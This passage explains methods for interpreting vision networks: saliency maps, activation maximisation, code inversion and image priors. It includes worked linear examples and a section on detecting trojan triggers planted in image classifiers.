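Combining saliency maps across images cannot reveal a pattern that none of the images contain. Lappe and colleagues found that some objects strongly activated a site but shared no visible feature with the bodies that activated it most. The neurons may have responded to something missing from the body images, although the model could also have failed to capture what the neurons respond to. Processing can also remove rare patterns. Yan and colleagues discard units that are active in too few images, which is sensible for building a reliable vocabulary but excludes units that detect unusual things.

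A fixed list of labels can also miss concepts. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit detecting an understandable concept scores badly if Broden has no label for it. LINE addresses this by generating new images. It starts with ImageNet's category names, has a language model propose further concepts, generates five images of each, and measures the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, it also tries a broader concept that summarises the best ones. In one case, the starting label was "pool table", but the unit responded more strongly to weightlifting.

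Zaigrajew and colleagues scored each name by how well the unit's activation separated generated images of the named concept from other images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison favours LINE because LINE also chooses its names by testing generated images. LINE can find patterns that are missing from the dataset, but only if the language model proposes them and the image generator can depict them.

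### Responses below the strongest

The strongest examples can also hide a pattern that is common in the dataset. The four-pixel unit *f* from earlier responds to brightness on the left and to a step from bright to dark on the right. Its activation is 3 for (2, 2, 0, 0) and 2 for the step (0, 0, 1.5, −1.5). If a dataset has many images like the first and no step stronger than the second, the top nine examples will all show brightness on the left, even if such steps are common.

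Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a similar split in a ResNet-50 channel. Its highest activations came from images of snow and skiing, while lower ones came from images of dog-like animals. To find out how much the lower activations matter, they set each channel to zero in turn and measured the effect on accuracy and loss (a measure of error) across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

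| Images included, strongest activations first | Average share of a channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The channel influences the network's answer about nine times as much in each of the top 15 images as in an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of its total influence. A description based on them therefore leaves out most of the cases in which the channel affects the result. These figures do not show how many different patterns activate the channel, because they measure only its influence on the network's answers.

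One remedy is to describe different levels of activation separately, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) do in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Oikarinen and Weng instead fit a weighted sum of concepts to the whole range of activations. For the snow channel, the largest weights include 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled".

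*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well names describe units across all images. Earlier studies had usually asked people whether a name fitted the images that activated a unit most strongly, which cannot show whether the unit stays inactive for other images of the same concept. The study covered 100 units in each of two networks. For each name, people marked which of 90 images contained the concept, and the researchers estimated how closely the concept's presence correlated with the unit's activation over the whole dataset.

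The average correlations for five naming methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. Describe-and-Dissect scored lowest, and a version of Oikarinen and Weng's method that used only one concept per unit scored highest. Oikarinen and colleagues think this version did best because it was the only method fitted to all activations, and that focusing on the strongest activations made the other methods' names too specific. They estimated that raters got 13% of answers wrong, which probably lowered all the scores. A single name also cannot fully describe a unit that responds to both skiing and dogs.

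## How inverting a network produces a unit's preferred input

Researchers can look beyond the images in a dataset by specifying a response inside the network and searching for an input that produces it. They call this *inverting* the network, but the term is loose because a network generally has no exact inverse. The four-pixel unit from earlier,

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*a*·*x* − 1) + ReLU(*b*·*x* − 1), with *a* = (1, 1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 0, 1, −1),

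outputs 3 for the images (2, 2, 0, 1), (0, −1, 2, −2) and (2, 0, 2, −1), and for infinitely many others. Nobody can work back from the 3 to a single image. An inversion method has to pick one of the many candidates, and its rule for picking helps determine what the picture looks like.

Inverting a network can mean activation maximisation, which targets a single unit, or code inversion, which targets a whole layer. Code inversion takes the layer's activations for a photograph, called the photograph's code, and searches for another image that produces the same activations.

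### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the image of a fixed length ‖*x*‖ that gives a unit the highest activation. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on it, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Their procedure has six steps:

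1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Run a backward pass to find the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises.

Step 3 computes the values from which a saliency map is made, but the loop keeps their signs and repeats the step on a new image each time.

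For the unit *f*, with a length of 3 and a step of one whole gradient, the three images above lead to different results:

| Starting image | First gradient | Activation at start | After one step | Final image | Final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3.13 | (2.1, 2.1, 0, 0) | 3.24 |
| (0, −1, 2, −2) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 3 | 3.13 | (0, 0, 2.1, −2.1) | 3.24 |
| (2, 0, 2, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3.63 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1.5) | 4 |

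The search can stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves. A search that starts from (2, 2, 0, 1) never finds the *b* pattern, because the part of the unit that responds to *b* stays off throughout. The highest activation comes from an image that combines both patterns, even if they never occur together in real images.

Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most of them led to roughly the same picture. They also fed each picture back into the network and found that it mostly activated the unit they had made it for. However, their networks had only a few layers and worked on handwritten digits or 12×12-pixel image patches.

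For a larger network, *Feature Visualization* describes optimising several images together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Without this term, optimisation for one unit produced a picture that suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. The varied set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details.

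The loop works for any number that the network computes. To visualise a class, Simonyan and colleagues maximised its score instead of its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from class scores, but suggests that the reason may instead be that softmax makes the search harder.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of the loop on ResNet-18, an image classifier. The target was a combination of units, picked out by a second network, that was active mainly for golf balls. The image began as random noise, then developed circular shapes, and finally showed the dimpled texture of golf balls.

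### Reproducing a layer's code

In code inversion, the goal is to match many activations at once. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and minimised

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*).

Φ(*x*) lists a layer's activations for the image *x*, and Φ₀ lists them for the target photograph. *R*(*x*) is an *image prior*, a penalty or restriction that keeps the result close to natural images, and λ sets its strength. The loop is the same as before, except that each step moves against the gradient to make the quantity small.

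Inverting the convolutional layers of a network much like AlexNet produced pictures that looked like the original photograph, with more blur from higher layers. Pictures from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in new arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, they showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. All these pictures produce nearly the same activations in the fully connected layers, so exact position and size have little effect on those activations.

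Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn codes into images, instead of running a new search for each photograph. The network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search. They trained it to minimise the squared error in the pixels, so its best possible output is the average of all natural images with the given code. If a pixel is white in half of those images and black in the other half, the output pixel is grey. Blur therefore indicates details that the code does not determine. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) criticises these reconstructions as over-smoothed for the same reason.

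The trained inverse recovered colours and rough positions even from AlexNet's class scores, whereas the search had lost both in the higher layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the higher layers retain more of this information than one might expect. But the trained inverse had also learned from its training photographs what images usually look like. When they gave it features that older, hand-designed methods had computed from greyscale images, it still often coloured the sky and grass correctly, though it sometimes chose a wrong colour. A colour in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the code contains it.

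### What the search finds for a linear unit

For a linear unit, *y* = *w*·*x*, algebra can replace the search and show exactly how the prior affects the result.

The class visualisations by Simonyan and colleagues used a penalty on the squared length of the image, which for this unit means maximising *w*·*x* − λ‖*x*‖². At the maximum the gradient is zero:

*w* − 2λ*x* = 0, so *x* = *w*/(2λ).

The result is the filter, scaled by a constant. Erhan and colleagues noted that fixing the input's length, as they did, also gives a picture proportional to the filter for units in the first layer. The data affect this calculation only through the weights, so the picture contains the same information as the signed gradient.

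Now replace the penalty with λ*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*, where Σ is the table of covariances between pixels and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. This penalty is small for images that differ from the average in ways that are common in the data, and large for images that differ in rare ways. The maximum is now at

*w* − 2λΣ⁻¹*x* = 0, so *x* = Σ*w*/(2λ).

The preferred input is therefore proportional to Σ*w*, the pattern that Haufe and colleagues estimate from data.

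In the lamp example, the filter is (1, −1), but the lamp lights only the left pixel. If the lamp and the room lighting vary independently with a variance of 1, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ*w* is (1, 0), the left pixel alone. The two penalties favour different images among those that give an output of 1:

| | Edge (0.5, −0.5) | Left pixel (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| ‖*x*‖² | 0.5 | 1 |
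| *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* | 1.25 | 1 |

In this example, *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* equals the square of the lamp's brightness plus the square of the lighting. Both images require a lamp brightness of 1, but the edge also requires a lighting value of −0.5, which makes it a less likely scene.

Inversion without a model of the data therefore shows the filter and not the pattern, just as the gradient does.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* why any penalty acts as an assumption about images. Maximising an activation *s*(*x*) minus a penalty λ*R*(*x*) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)). The factor exp(−λ*R*(*x*)) acts as a prior distribution over images. When the penalty uses the squared length, this prior describes images whose pixels vary independently, like the static on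 an untuned television.

A learned inverse does better in this respect. The linear prediction of the image *x* from the output *y* that minimizes squared error is *y* times cov[*x*, *y*]/var[*y*], and this ratio is again the pattern.

A penalty for roughness isn't enough. Adding κ(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² to the squared length penalises contrast between the two pixels, but the solution for the lamp unit, *w*/(2λ(1 + 2κ)), is still an edge, only fainter. The penalty treats both pixels alike, so it contains no information about which one the lamp lights.

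The derivation is exact only for linear units. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, and covariances describe only a small part of what makes a photograph look natural.

### Priors for photographs

In deep networks, searching without a prior usually produces noise and fine repetitive textures that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* links these textures to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. It attributes the textures partly to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers have tried many priors to suppress these textures.

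**Smoothness penalties.** Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels:

*R*(*x*) = Σ ((*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ)²)^(β/2).

Along a single row, a sudden jump of 4 and a gradual rise in four steps of 1 both add 4 to the penalty when β is 1. When β is 2, the jump adds 16 and the gradual rise still adds 4. With β = 1, the pictures had isolated spikes, and setting β to 2 removed them but washed out the edges. Blurring the image after every step also suppresses real edges along with the noise.

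At each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates, rescales or crops the image slightly before computing the gradient. This favors larger shapes, which still activate the unit after a small shift, over textures that activate it only in one exact position. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its pictures, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

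With **Fourier parameterisation**, the program adjusts the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. It first scales the waves so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy in typical images. This makes the quantities it adjusts roughly uncorrelated, which changes the direction of steepest ascent.

The linear unit shows why this helps. Suppose that *x* = *Cz*, where the entries of *z* are uncorrelated across the data and have variance 1, so that Σ = *CC*ᵀ. The gradient with respect to *z* is *C*ᵀ*w*, and a step in that direction changes the image by a multiple of *CC*ᵀ*w* = Σ*w*, so the image moves along the pattern instead of the filter.

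Waves give uncorrelated quantities only if neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the image. This is approximately true of photographs but not of the lamp images, where the left pixel varies more than the right. Averaging over positions gives both pixels a variance of 1.5, and the steps then follow the edge again. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the parameterisation only speeds up the search or also changes its results.

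Fourier parameterisation works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the technique produced pictures with far more fine detail than photographs when applied to a vision transformer. The paper's method, MACO, sets the strength of every wave to its average in natural images and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall. The researchers chose this because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

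To test the pictures, Fel and colleagues made one for each of 500 ImageNet categories and showed them to six other classifiers. When they made the pictures from a ResNet, these classifiers named the intended category for 82–97% of the MACO pictures, compared with 20–64% of those made with Fourier parameterisation.

Fixing the magnitudes can also force irrelevant content into a picture. For a two-pixel image, the waves are the sum and the difference of the pixels, and the phases are their signs. If the constraint sets the sum to 2 or −2 and the difference to 1 or −1, the lamp unit reaches its highest output, 1, for both (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). Each image contains strong room lighting, which has no effect on the unit. Fel and colleagues make unimportant regions transparent, based on the average gradient over the whole search. This averaging resembles SmoothGrad, so the picture of what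 the unit prefers also includes a map of where the important regions are.

**Learned generators.** A program can also search the inputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. This produces the most photographic pictures, but it is hard to tell which features come from the unit and which come from the generator. Fel and colleagues avoided generators for this reason.

### Matching the statistics of real images

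Two recent methods model natural images more closely. One of them, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), adjusts the synthesised image until the activations within each channel have a similar distribution to those in 50 reference images, instead of maximising the activation.

For example, a channel might have activations of 6, 9, 7 and 8 at four positions in the synthesised image, which suggests a pattern repeated across the picture. Its activations in the reference images, sorted from lowest to highest, might average 0, 0, 1 and 9. VITAL pairs the two sets of values by rank, so the targets for the four positions are 0, 9, 0 and 1. Minimising the squared differences keeps the strongest response and removes most of the repetition. The pairing ignores position, which helps explain why details can end up in unrealistic arrangements, as in some of the paper's pictures of cats.

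To visualise a category, VITAL uses random training photographs of that category as references. For an internal unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most. It also multiplies the activations by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, so that the image generated for a beak detector does not include the grass that often appears with a bird's beak.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether the image–text model CLIP could name the category from pictures made for a ResNet-50:

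| Images | Correct by CLIP | Correct by the ResNet-50 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 99.9% |

CLIP named 69.1% of real photographs correctly, so it recognised VITAL's pictures almost as easily. MACO did much worse in this test than in those by Fel and colleagues. The two papers used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, and neither paper explains the gap. The gap suggests that results for a visualisation method depend heavily on its settings.

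For 90 internal units, Görgün and colleagues compared the synthesised images with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. The synthesised image activated the unit more strongly in about 56% of comparisons for VITAL, 31% for Fourier parameterisation and 26% for MACO. So the last two methods, which try to maximise activation, usually produced less of it than the real images did.

In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's pictures as better matches to category names and to real patches that activate a unit, and they described the categories more accurately from its pictures. The comparison with real patches favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from the statistics of such patches. Since its references come from the dataset, a pattern that never appears there is unlikely to appear in its pictures, so VITAL loses one of the advantages of inversion.

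Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let *p* be the distribution of natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation of interest. They seek the distribution *q* that is closest to *p* while having an average activation of at least *m*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over images drawn from *q*. The solution is

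*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*)),

where β depends on *m*. This makes strongly activating images more common without excluding the rest. For example, suppose that 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%, and the average activation rises from 0.12 to 0.63.

If the lamp and the lighting follow normal distributions, this calculation for the lamp unit raises the lamp's average brightness by β and leaves the distribution of the lighting unchanged. The average of the samples therefore lies along the pattern, (1, 0). Any single sample still contains some room lighting, but comparing several shows that only the lamp is consistently bright.

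Zhou and colleagues draw such samples for real networks with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small denoising steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation and nudges the image in the direction that raises it.

They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. These features were not single neurons but combinations that a second network had extracted from a layer's activations. The comparison included MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through text prompts:

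| | MACO | DiffExplainer | KL-minimal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Image quality (NRQM) | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Clarity of the shared concept, rated by people (1–4) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The new method's pictures are clearer at a similar level of activation. But only four people gave ratings, and they judged whether a set of images had a clear common theme. A clear theme can still be the wrong description of a unit. The method is also slower than ordinary activation maximisation and uses more memory.

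### What a stronger prior adds

A stronger prior generally makes the picture look more natural, but the network's response to it often matches the specified response less closely. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the class scores with a weak smoothness penalty, the resulting codes differed from the target by 5.3% of the average distance between the codes of different photographs. A penalty 100 times as strong raised the error to 8.5% but made the pictures easier to interpret. With much weaker penalties, the codes matched very accurately but the images barely resembled natural ones.

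Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off for activation maximisation on a vision transformer. With cropping and noise, MACO's images reached an average class score of about 5. Without either, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs by both of the paper's measures.

A prior can also add content that the unit does not respond to, or that lowers its activation. For the slightly inaccurate lamp filter from earlier, (1, −0.9), the penalty based on Σ gives a picture proportional to (2, 1), the same misleading pattern as before. Darkening the right pixel of (2, 1) to 0 would raise the output from 1.1 to 2.

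Something similar seems to happen with real categories. When Görgün and colleagues visualised the category "agaric", a type of mushroom, the version with relevance scores concentrated on the cap and its colouring, while the version without them showed more of the mushroom. They describe this as a choice between a picture that people can easily understand and one that is faithful to what the network uses.

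A feature's activation alone may constrain little of the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues generated four images, increasing the influence of a text prompt from one to the next. The content changed substantially, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

Strengthening the prior reduces noise but can also hide unnatural inputs that the network responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their natural-image prior. Fel and colleagues note that an image may have to depart from natural-image statistics to reveal some of what a network has learned, including spurious features.

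## Which questions need a map and which need inversion

The choice between a saliency map and inversion depends mainly on whether the question is about one photograph or about the unit in general. Some questions need both or neither.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Where in this photograph is the evidence for the answer? | Saliency map |
| Did this decision rely on the watermark? | Saliency map, then covering the watermark |
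| Which property of the marked region counts? | Activation maximisation, then edited images |
| What else activates the unit? | Several varied runs of activation maximisation, with dataset examples |
| What can change without altering the response? | Code inversion |
| Does a pattern missing from the data activate the unit? | Activation maximisation |
| What does the unit respond to in this photograph? | Both |
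| How does the unit compute its response? | Reading the weights |
| Does the unit affect the network's answer? | Ablation or contribution analysis |

### Questions about one photograph

When a network misclassifies a photograph, a map can show whether the support for the wrong answer came from the object or the background. A map can also help check a specific suspicion, such as whether the network relied on a watermark. If the map highlights the watermark, the next step is to cover it and run the network again. A large drop in the class score is good evidence that this decision relied on the watermark.

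Inversion cannot show which features a network used to classify a particular photograph. Suppose a network recognises horses both by their shape and by a photographer's watermark that appears in many horse pictures. A synthesised image for "horse" might contain something like the watermark. This would suggest that the network can use the watermark, but it would not show whether the network did so for a particular photograph.

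Even when a question calls for a map, the map can be wrong. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on networks with a *trojan*, a planted flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when the image contains a certain *trigger*. For triggers that were small pasted pictures, they knew which pixels a correct map should mark. Most of the methods struggled to match those pixels better than a simple edge detector did. This test is strict, because a map that marks only the eyes of a pasted smiley face would score badly even though it could alert a person to the trigger.

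### Which property of the marked region counts

When two properties occupy the same pixels, as the colour and texture of grass do, inversion can sometimes separate them. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an ImageNet classifier. The unit seems to detect baseballs, judging by its dataset examples, but activation maximisation for it produces stripes. A saliency map that marked the stitching on each ball would fit either a baseball detector or a stripe detector.

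According to the article, optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with those causes. If a unit responds to a kind of stripe that appears mostly on baseballs in the dataset, the photographs that activate it most will show baseballs. Optimisation can change any pixel, so it favours adding the rest of the ball only if the ball also raises the activation.

The label "baseball detector" could still be correct in the other sense of "detects", since the unit's activation may be higher for ImageNet images that contain baseballs. But the label would be a poor guide to how the unit responds to an image of a striped shirt.

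*Feature Visualization* warns that a stronger prior risks bringing back the misleading correlations. A generator trained on photographs might turn the stripes back into a baseball, so a weak prior suits this question better.

The synthesised picture only suggests a hypothesis about the unit. Researchers can test it by measuring the unit's response to striped cloth and to plain white balls. They could have run this test without inversion, but only if they had already thought of stripes.

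### What else activates the unit

To find more than one pattern, *Feature Visualization* uses the reward for differences described earlier. For each image, the program measures how strongly each pair of channels responds together at each position and sums this over all positions. It then penalises images whose sums are similar. Because the sums do not include position, moving a pattern elsewhere in the image does not count as a difference.

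For one GoogLeNet unit, this produced several kinds of ball, which are variations on one idea. For the polysemantic unit mentioned earlier, it produced cats, foxes and cars.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found less obvious cases. They collected GoogLeNet's activations at one position in each of a million ImageNet images, grouped similar activations, and inverted the average of each group. When they compared the groups that support "great white shark" with those that support "grey whale", one group seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and using a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

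They also tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant category. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two out of five images. As a control, they used patches of random noise to test whether a patch works just by covering up evidence for the correct answer.

Carter and colleagues call these detectors "multi-use" and point out that the different things each one responds to look alike. The shark detector may therefore respond to a single pattern, such as red or pink next to white, that occurs on both sharks and baseballs. This explanation is less plausible for the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

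Like dataset examples, the procedure shows only activations that occur in the sampled images. But it did reveal what would happen if someone combined a whale and a baseball, a combination few photographs show.

When a unit is polysemantic, a set of varied pictures may still leave its role unclear. Many researchers therefore now study combinations of units, as Zhou and colleagues and Flovik did. The second network that extracts these combinations, called features, is typically a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large set. Researchers still have to find out what activates each feature.

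### What can change without altering the response

Code inversion suits this question because it looks for different images that produce the same activations. The four-pixel unit *f* from earlier adds up the outputs of two first-layer units, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) and ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄ − 1). For the image (2, 2, 0, 0), those outputs are 3 and 0, which together are the first layer's code:

| Image | First-layer code | Activation of *f* |
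|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 2, −2) | 0, 3 | 3 |

Code inversion could return any of the first three images. Comparing them shows that the code stays the same when the left two pixels divide the same total brightness differently, or when the right two brighten equally.

Any image change that leaves a layer's whole code the same also leaves every unit above that layer the same. But a single unit's activation may also stay the same when the code changes. Code inversion of the first layer would never return the fourth image for the code (3, 0), although *f* has the same activation for that image as it does for that code. Finding the image requires a search that targets *f* alone.

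*Feature Accentuation* notes that inverting a later layer produces an image that differs from the original in ways the layer is insensitive to. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions, for example, flamingos moved and multiplied. Comparing inversions from successive layers therefore gives a rough idea of where the network stops representing a property such as exact position, provided that the image prior did not supply that property.

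### Triggers that are missing from the data

Suppose someone has trained a network to label a photograph "cicada" when it contains a fork. If the available photographs contain no forks, dataset examples and their saliency maps cannot reveal this behavior, but inversion might.

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet data that they had altered:

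| Type of trigger | Example | Altered training images | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work in any image, and the other half work only in images of one category. A green star, for example, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect its classification of other objects. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of the triggers.

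Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to synthesise images for each affected category. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options based on the images. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method was generally successful for style triggers.

How a method represented the image made a large difference. Activation maximisation showed no convincing success with Fourier parameterisation, but it was among the best methods when a small network generated the image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Two methods that used an image generator to make patches also did well. They pasted the patches into photographs and adjusted them until the network gave the wrong answer.

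Visualising the class score worked better than visualising internal neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because several neurons usually detect a trigger together, and the pictures for individual neurons show many irrelevant things. Their way of choosing neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary test images and kept the ten neurons that raised the class score most. This would tend to miss the most informative neurons, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on images without it, and doubling zero has no effect.

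The benchmark has only 12 triggers, and answering a multiple-choice question is easier than describing a trigger from scratch. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

### Later work on finding triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same benchmark. One entry, which fine-tuned an image generator to produce patches, set a record. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

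Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. These were the record-setting generator and TextCAVs, which did not synthesise any images. TextCAVs started with a list of words from a language model and used CLIP, the image–text model, to translate each word into a direction in the network's activations. It then used the gradient to measure how much moving in that direction would raise the class score. To separate triggers from ordinary associations, it looked for words that affected this network more than they affected a normal ImageNet classifier.

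TextCAVs shows that researchers can find a pattern that is missing from the data without inversion, by using gradients to test named concepts instead of marking pixels. But the method needs a clean network for comparison, and it cannot find a trigger that isn't among the concepts tested.

Another entry, Prototype Generation, found three of the four triggers by activation maximisation with a weak prior. It reported that maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind the category's stronger natural features. A picture for "lawn mower" mostly shows lawn mowers, even if a spoon also raises the score. Switching to a different objective reduced this problem but did not remove it. Two other entries penalised any resemblance to the target category. A synthesised image that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that there is no trigger.

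*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams built programs to detect automatically whether a trained model contains a trojan. The review describes trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan, as "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, took much less computation and worked best on small models with known examples for comparison.

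Attribution also had some success in the programme. In a test with detectors of malicious PDF files, one team trained a separate classifier to distinguish clean detectors from trojaned ones by their attributions. It scored up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that attributions can reveal a trojan, but the classifier had to be trained on trojaned models, and its output does not describe the trigger.

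Inversion can detect a trojan without accurately recovering its trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that recovered triggers have often looked unlike the originals even when the method correctly identified the affected category. Such triggers can still be good enough for repairing the network by training it to ignore them. Once the category is known, even randomly generated images can serve as the trigger for this training and bring the attack's success rate below 30%, so a successful repair is poor evidence that the recovered trigger is accurate. *Isolate Trigger* argues that accuracy matters more for newer attacks, which hide the trigger among features of the original image, because an imprecise method may recover those features instead.

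Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a network picks up from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Dataset examples can help find these because the pattern is in the data. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that steers an image generator with text prompts. Its test cases include 15 ImageNet categories for which the network's top five features are all spurious shortcuts of this kind, and 15 with only genuine features. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods can convey only what fits into a prompt.

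### What a unit responds to in a given photograph

A photograph of an iguana raises several of GoogLeNet's class scores. A saliency map for each score shows which parts of the photograph raise it, but not which features in those parts are responsible. A feature visualisation for each class shows features that raise its score, but it can be hard to relate them to the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* combines the two methods by exaggerating whatever in the photograph raises a chosen score.

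The method starts with the photograph *x*₀ instead of random noise and searches for the image *x* that maximises

*s*(*x*) − λ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*₀)‖,

where *s* is the class score or a unit's activation, and Φ lists the activations of an early layer. The first term is the goal of activation maximisation. The second is like the goal of code inversion and keeps the new image close to the photograph in the early layer. The program adjusts the image through its Fourier waves. At each step, it averages the result over 16 random crops with added noise, applying the same crop and noise to the photograph so that the comparison is fair.

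Both λ and the layer where the distance is measured affect the result. If λ is too small, the image drifts far from the photograph, and if it is too large, nothing meaningful changes. When the distance is measured in an early layer, the program mostly exaggerates details already in the photograph. Measuring it in pixels instead leads to faint patterns spread over the entire image, and measuring it in a late layer lets the program add new objects all over the photograph.

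The resulting pictures can help explain mistakes. GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and the accentuated image suggests that the network mistook a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. It classified an archery photograph as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips looked like a handle and their grey shafts like a blade.

However, accentuation can add something to a photograph that was not there. When the researchers accentuated the class scores that the iguana photograph lowered most, one result contained parts of a school bus. A viewer could conclude that the network detected something like a school bus in the iguana, even though the photograph had lowered the score for that class.

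A linear unit shows why the change by itself is misleading. For *y* = *w*·*x*, with a squared penalty on the distance in pixels, the method maximises *w*·*x* − λ‖*x* − *x*₀‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

*w* − 2λ(*x* − *x*₀) = 0, so *x* = *x*₀ + *w*/(2λ).

The change is *w*/(2λ) for every photograph. With the lamp unit's filter, (1, −1), and λ = 0.5:

| Original image | Output | Accentuated image | Change | Attribution (*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) |
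|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (4, −1) | (1, −1) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 3) | −3 | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) |

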